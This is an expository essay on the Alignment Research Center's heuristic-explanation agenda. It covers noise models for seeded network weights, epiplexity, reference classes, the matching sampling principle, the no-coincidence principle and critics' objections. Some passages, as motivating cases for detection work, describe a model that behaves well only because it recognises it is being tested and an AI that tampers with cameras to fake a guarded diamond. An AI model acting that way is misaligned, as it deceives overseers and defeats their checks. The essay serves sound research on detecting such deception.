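Initial weights are a more important case, because they rarely come from real coin flips. JAX, a machine learning library, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose it generates the 16 million random bits behind a network's million weights. Those bits take up 2 megabytes, but the seed and the program that produce them take up only a few kilobytes, well under 1% as much, so by the algorithmic definition the untrained network is about as far from noise as anything of its size can be.

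So the guarantee illustrated by the picture of rain doesn't apply, because it covers only residues with low deficiency. The limit in the example above was about 800 bits, and the seeded weights have a deficiency of nearly 16 million bits. Yet the noise assumption worked well in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where the random weights presumably also came from a seed.

Finzi and colleagues use quicksort, a sorting method that can make random choices, to explain why this kind of substitution works. If quicksort took noticeably longer with pseudorandom choices than with truly random ones, timing it would be a practical way to tell the two apart, and a good pseudorandom generator rules out any such test.

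The same argument applies to estimates about networks. Suppose cumulant propagation made much larger errors on seeded weights than on truly random ones. Sampling the network's outputs and comparing their average with the estimate would then again be a practical test for telling the two kinds of weights apart. However, the argument covers only errors that someone can feasibly measure, so it doesn't rule out larger errors in the estimated rate of an event too rare to sample.

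Learning the seed would barely improve the estimate, because cumulant propagation already uses every weight, and no known shortcut uses the seed to calculate the dependencies it leaves out. An explainer can therefore know exactly why every weight has its value and still need a noise model.

The seed may also be easy to guess. Researchers often choose seeds such as 0 or 42, so anyone who knows the generator can check the likely ones against the first few weights. The weights would then fail a practical test of randomness, but the network's behaviour would not change.

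After training, the short description consists of the seed, the training code and the data. With unlimited computation, this description would explain every fact about the network, because a program could repeat the training and then check every input. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know how often the network fails and lacks the computation to check every input.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

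The seeded weights show that a definition of noise needs a limit on computation. But adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity isn't enough, because the generator is fast as well as short. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which applies a time limit to the two-part code and averages over everything the source could have produced. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities and draw samples within the limit, they choose the one that minimises

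|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, or the amount of structure. The average is the time-bounded entropy, which is the amount that remains random.

For n coin flips, the epiplexity is a small constant and the entropy is n bits. For a string of alternating 0s and 1s, both are small. For the output of a good generator with an unknown random seed, Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy is almost n bits and the epiplexity almost constant. The seeded weights therefore count as noise, although their Shannon entropy, the standard measure, would be only the length of the seed.

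A time limit can also create structure. Someone with unlimited time needs only the rules of the Game of Life to predict it. Someone who doesn't have time to simulate every step does better by also learning how gliders and other common objects behave. The amounts of structure and noise therefore depend on how much time the observer has for computation.

Epiplexity can be estimated by training a neural network on the data. A rough estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens, then stays there. The area is 3 million bits, which is the estimated structure. If the data to be described contain 100 million tokens, the estimated noise is 4 bits for each token, or 400 million bits. Real datasets typically show a difference this large. But any pattern the network fails to learn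 is counted as noise, so a better model could overturn this claim too.

The theory is less developed than the measurements. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity they see in some natural data, and the proof doesn't produce an example of such a source.

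As with the hash function, the amount of structure depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to finance, including simulated market crises. An observer who sees only the simulated prices has a lot to learn, but the epiplexity can drop sharply once she has the simulator's code. Similarly, a network's weights may contain structure for a researcher who has only the weights, but very little for one who also has the training recipe.

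Epiplexity is a property of a source of data, not of a single object. It suits unexplained activations because every new input provides another example. It is harder to apply to unexplained weights because a network has only one set of them, so someone has to decide which population the network came from.

### Changing the reference class

Hilton also had to choose a reference class for his circuit. He chose one in which coin flips decide every gate and every NOT, and he concedes that this choice was somewhat arbitrary. The table shows the surprise of his full explanation under five reference classes.

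| Reference class | Surprise of the explanation (bits) |
|---|---|
| Coin flips decide every gate and NOT | 23 |
| The same, but three-quarters of gates are ORs | 25.3 |
| 1% of circuits are built as mirror images, the rest by coin flips | 6.6 |
| Half are built as mirror images, the rest by coin flips | 1 |
| All are built as mirror images | 0 |

These are new calculations. When three-quarters of the gates are ORs, the final OR accounts for only 0.4 bits. But the chance that a pair of corresponding gates contains one AND and one OR falls from 1/2 to 3/8, so each of the seven pairs accounts for 1.4 bits. The NOTs still account for 15 bits. When 1% of circuits are mirror images, the explanation has a probability of about 1 in 100, or 6.6 bits.

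The reference class also affects whether there is anything to explain. If half the circuits in the class are mirror images, more than half always output TRUE, so this behaviour carries less than 1 bit of surprise even before we examine the gates.

Each of these classes is reasonable. Someone who doesn't know where the circuit came from should get 23 bits, and Hilton, who built it as a mirror image, should get 0. A trained network is more like the cases in between, because researchers know that training selected it but not which patterns training tends to produce.

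Mixing several classes is one way to depend less on any single class. If a class has weight w in the mixture, the surprise under the mixture is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than under that class alone. With eight equally weighted classes, the surprise is therefore at most 3 bits more than under the class that gives the lowest surprise.

If we extend the mixture to every class that a program can compute, the surprise of a string x becomes K(x), up to a constant. This is the nearest thing to a neutral reference class, but no program can compute K(x), and weights generated from a seed count as structure under it. A time limit would make it computable, but its value would then depend on the type of computer. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that with a time limit, even the best machine matches the others only if it gets more time than they do.

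Hilton wants to let explanations use other reference classes, or combine several. He is also open to "subjective" classes that don't seem to correspond to any precise distribution. With a subjective class, two people could agree about every gate in a circuit and still disagree about the total surprise. He accepts that many of ARC's heuristic arguments, and the surprise accounting applied to them, remain ambiguous or informal.

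In 2024, Hilton said that ARC was preparing a paper on reference classes and related topics, but that the core issue remained unresolved. It is unclear whether that paper has appeared. In October 2024, Christiano and colleagues, including Hilton, published their paper on the properties that a heuristic estimator should have. One of these is "iterated estimation", which means that an explainer's best guess at what she will estimate after seeing more arguments should equal her present estimate. In ARC's example of the twenty square roots, someone whose estimate is 90.5 after the first root should expect it to be 90.5 after the second as well. This is a useful consistency check, but ordinary averages pass it under every reference class, so we can't use it to choose one.

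## Which unexplained details need an explanation, and which only need computing?

If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it continues with "Obama". The network learned only that the second word usually follows the first. The reason a man of that name appears so often in the training data is historical, and nothing inside the network explains it. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, calls such facts empirical regularities. In 2025 he published a series of posts about obstacles to ARC's plans, and ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections. He thinks empirical regularities are where the plans are most likely to fail.

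ARC had hoped to find an explanation for anything a network does. Empirical regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack", are exceptions, and Matolcsi worries that nobody knows which behaviors should count as exceptions. Suppose a model behaves well in every test in which the prompt asks it to. An explainer could treat this as another regularity the model learned from its training data and look no further. But the model might behave well only because it has worked out that it is being tested, which is what ARC's research is meant to detect.

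### Rationing the effort

ARC earlier proposed an algorithm that would build the explanation piece by piece, without a rule separating the details that need explaining from those that only need computing. The algorithm's computation would be limited to some percentage of what training takes. A loss function would score the explanation by how much each piece matters, so the algorithm would start with whatever was important and easy to explain. ARC hoped the algorithm would explain everything that could hide deception before it reached the limit.

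This loss function would have to give the algorithm no credit for explaining "Obama follows Barack" further, but reward it for finding out if a model behaves well in tests as a way to gain power. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building one.

Some facts have a deeper explanation that the model never learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects them. Deriving both facts from gravity seems better than listing them separately. But an algorithm rewarded for finding such connections could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which played no part in the model's behaviour, and never reach the deception. ARC could reward only explanations that the model has learned, but Matolcsi doubts that this idea has a clear meaning.

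ARC also considered working backwards from harm. A trusted weaker model, given plenty of time to think, would judge whether each action of a stronger model was catastrophic. The explanation would then only have to cover why the weaker model almost never flags an action. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no method for tracing a flag back to the relevant parts of the stronger model.

A commenter argued that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to derive the falling of apples and pears from something more general. The model learns this distinction as gradient descent lowers the loss. Perhaps a loss function for explanations could work the same way. However, a language model learns these things because they improve its predictions. An explanation of a hidden motive may not improve any prediction about the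 training data, so the loss function would have to reward it on some other basis.

### Letting computation absorb the details

A 2026 comment, apparently by Christiano, gives a different answer. The writer mentions being back at ARC and says that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system.

ARC previously imagined treating some facts about a computation as brute facts, such as the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano found this worrying, because an explainer who can take the value of a queen for granted might also take a model's honesty for granted. He now wants an estimator to derive such facts. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, the estimator should be able to calculate that figure from the program's workings, more accurately than someone could by playing many games.

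AlphaZero is a program that learned board games by playing against itself. As ARC points out, it had no training set, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine everything about it. Someone who can't explain its play therefore can't attribute the unexplained part to regularities in the data.

A large network has countless details that follow no pattern, and an explanation can cover everything without listing them all. In the new plan, the explanation records the network's structure, and the estimator computes as many of the patternless details as it has time for. Nobody has to decide in advance which details need an explanation. For a network with a trillion weights, Christiano hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer any typical question about the network.

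### The matching sampling principle

ARC's standard for such an explanation is the matching sampling principle. Suppose a network M with weights θ takes two random strings of bits, a context c and an input x. Given a context, the estimator has to find the network's average output over all inputs. In the chess example, the context could be a position and the input could be the players' random choices.

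The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times the size of θ, such that for every tolerance ε above zero:

1. G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output:
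   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs. If ε is 0.01, G can use about as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network. G's typical error can be at most 0.5 percentage points for an output that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise.

The context prevents cheating. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could state it and the estimator could copy it. With 100-bit contexts there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, too many to write down. But ARC can't demand accuracy in every context, because a context might encode an arbitrary computer program, and the explanation can't describe a program chosen after the explanation is written.

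ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that the estimator must never assume that the cases it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. ARC gives the example of an estimator whose default guess for a network's average output is 0. It runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Because it still assumes 0 for the inputs it hasn't checked, it has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 if the inputs have 20 bits. Sampling would give 1, but the estimator can give that answer only if the explanation supplies a reason for it.

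Answering zero without checking can also be an advantage. Suppose we want the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores behave like unrelated coin flips, the average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero. An estimator that answers zero without checking anything is then about 30 times as accurate as the average of a million samples. Nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated, although according to ARC it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes. If the scores turn out to be related, ARC bets that someone could point out why and that the estimator could use that as advice.

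### A 49% that nobody has to explain

Eric Neyman of ARC illustrates what belongs in an explanation with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Mean propagation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is about 49%. If the outputs on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs were like independent coin flips, the share of 1s would differ from 50% by far less than a trillionth of a percentage point. So some structure must account for the gap of one percentage point.

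If several gates share the same inputs, the explanation should include the resulting correlations, so that the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, which leaves 1,024 different cases. The circuit outputs 1 in about 502 of them. That is 10 fewer than half, and the number of heads in 1,024 fair coin flips typically differs from half by 16. The 49% is unremarkable once the explanation includes which ten bits matter, so Neyman leaves it out of the explanation. The estimator computes it by running the circuit on all 1,024 cases. Sampling would take about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%.

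The estimator still has an advantage if it can't afford all 1,024 runs. It checks as many cases as it can and assumes that half of the others give 1. These are the typical errors in percentage points, newly calculated for this example:

| Runs of the circuit | Estimator that knows the ten bits | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 15.8 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 1.6 |

The estimator's advantage over sampling is smallest when there is time to compute a large share of the cases but not all of them. This is why ARC claims only that an estimator can always match sampling. ARC expects estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit.

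### A network selected for being unlucky

Neyman makes an exception to the rule that explanations leave out chance results. Suppose training generated a million circuits that each depend on ten bits, and kept the one that outputs 1 least often. We should expect that circuit to output 1 on about 434 of the 1,024 possible inputs, or 42%.

An explanation that mentioned only the ten bits would now mislead the estimator. With 512 runs, it would find about 217 cases that give 1, assume another 256 among the cases it hadn't checked, and estimate 46%. Its error would be 3.8 percentage points, while sampling's would typically be 2.2. The count of 217 is suspicious because it is more than three standard deviations below 256, but a mechanistic estimator can't assume that the unchecked cases are similar to the checked ones.

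If the explanation includes the fact that this circuit was the lowest of a million, the estimator can start from 42% and do far better than sampling. ARC's refined rule is that an explanation should include something unusual if the training process selected for it, but leave it out if it happened by accident. Whether the 42% needs an explanation therefore depends on the circuit's history, so two identical circuits could need different explanations.

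The estimator has to use the report without checking it. Running all 1,024 cases would confirm that the circuit is unusual, but it would also make the report unnecessary, and a real network has far too many cases to run. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes ARC's goal as predictions that are "certifiably" at least as accurate as sampling. In a case like this, this guarantee holds only on average over training runs.

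### The no-coincidence principle

The matching sampling principle assumes that if an estimate is wrong by more than chance allows, there is some structure that would correct it. Hilton applied the same idea to his circuit. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the no-coincidence principle, meaning that an outrageous coincidence should have a reason. ARC accepts that heuristic arguments can fail, but claims that a more sophisticated argument explains each failure.

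One of ARC's examples is a reversible circuit, whose input can always be recovered from its output. Such a circuit shuffles the possible inputs. With eight bits there are 256 inputs, and a random shuffle leaves all of them in place with probability about 2⁻¹⁶⁸⁴. If a long, messy circuit returned every input unchanged, we would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first.

The principle also suggests why an explanation needn't be much larger than the network. Each independent coincidence with a 1 in 2 chance rules out half of the networks that were still possible. A network that takes up N bits is one of 2ᴺ, so about N such coincidences leave only one candidate. ARC argues that it would also be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than that without redundancy.

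Neyman turned the principle into a mathematical conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, and Dunbar and Aaronson adapted it to neural networks. Neyman's conjecture allows a fast checker to wrongly accept an explanation for at most 1% of random circuits. If the checker could never make this mistake, any explanation it accepted would be a proof, so every circuit with the unlikely property would need a short proof. The 1% leaves room for heuristic arguments. The conjecture only requires these explanations to exist, and there might still be no feasible way to find them.

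Matolcsi finds the general principle plausible but dubious. He and his colleagues at ARC went through many famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the statement. He wasn't convinced in the case of the Basel problem, which asks why 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, or of Jacobi's four-square theorem, which counts the ways to write a number as a sum of four squares. But simplicity is hard to judge without a formal language for heuristic arguments, and Matolcsi thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics.

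The Hadamard conjecture worries Matolcsi more. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC could find no simple argument for it. If we presume that the condition on each pair of rows is independent of the others, the expected number of 20-by-20 Hadamard matrices is about 2⁻⁷⁶, yet they exist. Algebraic constructions account for many sizes, but nobody has found one that covers them all. ARC therefore has to believe that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. He puts the chance that ARC's ambitious plan will work at about zero.

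### Does the line move to the data?

A language model, unlike AlphaZero, learns from data that people produced. Before 2026, some ARC researchers considered avoiding this problem by having a second network generate the inputs from random numbers, which would make the whole system computational. But the second network also has to learn from real data, so explaining it raises the same question. One of the researchers conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities.

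Christiano would take facts about the data as given and derive the model's behaviour from them. An explainer can assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a fact about the data, but has to derive that the model behaves well when asked, which is a fact about what the model computes. ARC justifies this distinction by pointing out that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nature has not optimised the data this way. An explainer can therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as her understanding of the model is mechanistic.

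Learning about the data first can also make the estimate more accurate. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and a network outputs 1 when its input is above 3. This happens on 0.135% of inputs. If we run the network on 10,000 examples, about 13 or 14 will be above 3, and the typical error in our estimate is 27%. If we use the examples only to estimate the mean, and calculate the rest, the typical error is about 3%. This works only because we know the inputs are Gaussian, so the explainer still needs a noise model for the data, even though she no longer needs one for the network in this example. If the inputs' tail has a different shape, the calculation can be badly wrong, as it was for the Gaussian fits that Wu and Hilton tested.

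An explainer might still claim, as a fact about the data, that it contains only inputs on which the model behaves well. Christiano considers this possible in principle, since someone could have drawn inputs at random and discarded every one on which the model misbehaved. But describing that procedure requires describing the model, so the fact is about as complicated as the model. By contrast, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up only a tiny set of parameters. Christiano would prefer the simplest facts from which the explainer can derive the model's performance, so he sees no need for a sharp line. Sometimes nothing simpler exists, as with the memorised answers to 1,000 unrelated questions.

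This moves the problem to the data and makes it smaller. An explainer who can't account for something the model computes can no longer leave it unexplained by calling it a regularity. The explainer still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano's rule is to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. In Matolcsi's example, the explainer could list the falling apples and the orbiting Moon as separate facts, and wouldn't have to rediscover gravity if those facts were enough to predict the loss.

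But the loss is an average, so a fact that matters only on very rare inputs hardly affects it. The matching sampling principle has a similar gap, because its error condition is an average over contexts. If a context has a probability of one in a million, the squared error there can be nearly a million times the permitted average. Christiano acknowledges that a very specific question may need extra advice. If it takes n bits to pick out the question, the explanation may need another n bits. A question about one rare and dangerous situation could be that specific.

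ARC has not tested any of this on real data. ARC's latest blog post, its May 2026 update, describes handling real data as a series of bounded technical questions that the group hasn't got around to. Christiano thinks ARC could test his approach fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, but it can't yet do that for the network with 432 weights.

The separation between model and data is least clear when a model acts in a world that contains other agents. An explainer can learn from samples that a calculator gives correct answers, but people are harder to deal with. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and filling the shelves is their job, and he thinks any concise explanation of such events has to refer to goals. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the explanation is that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to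 show a diamond. That explanation would fit both an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

For the AI itself, ARC would reject this explanation and derive the behaviour from the weights. But if the AI hires people or builds a second AI to do the job, they become part of the environment, and the explainer would learn about them from samples. ARC's reason for trusting samples doesn't apply to the second AI, which may have been optimised to look good. ARC already makes an exception for data that someone has deliberately poisoned. Christiano agrees that an explainer would be uncertain about the second AI, and adds that the first AI would be too. ARC's methods are meant to align systems of the current kind, and he doesn't claim that those systems will align whatever they build.
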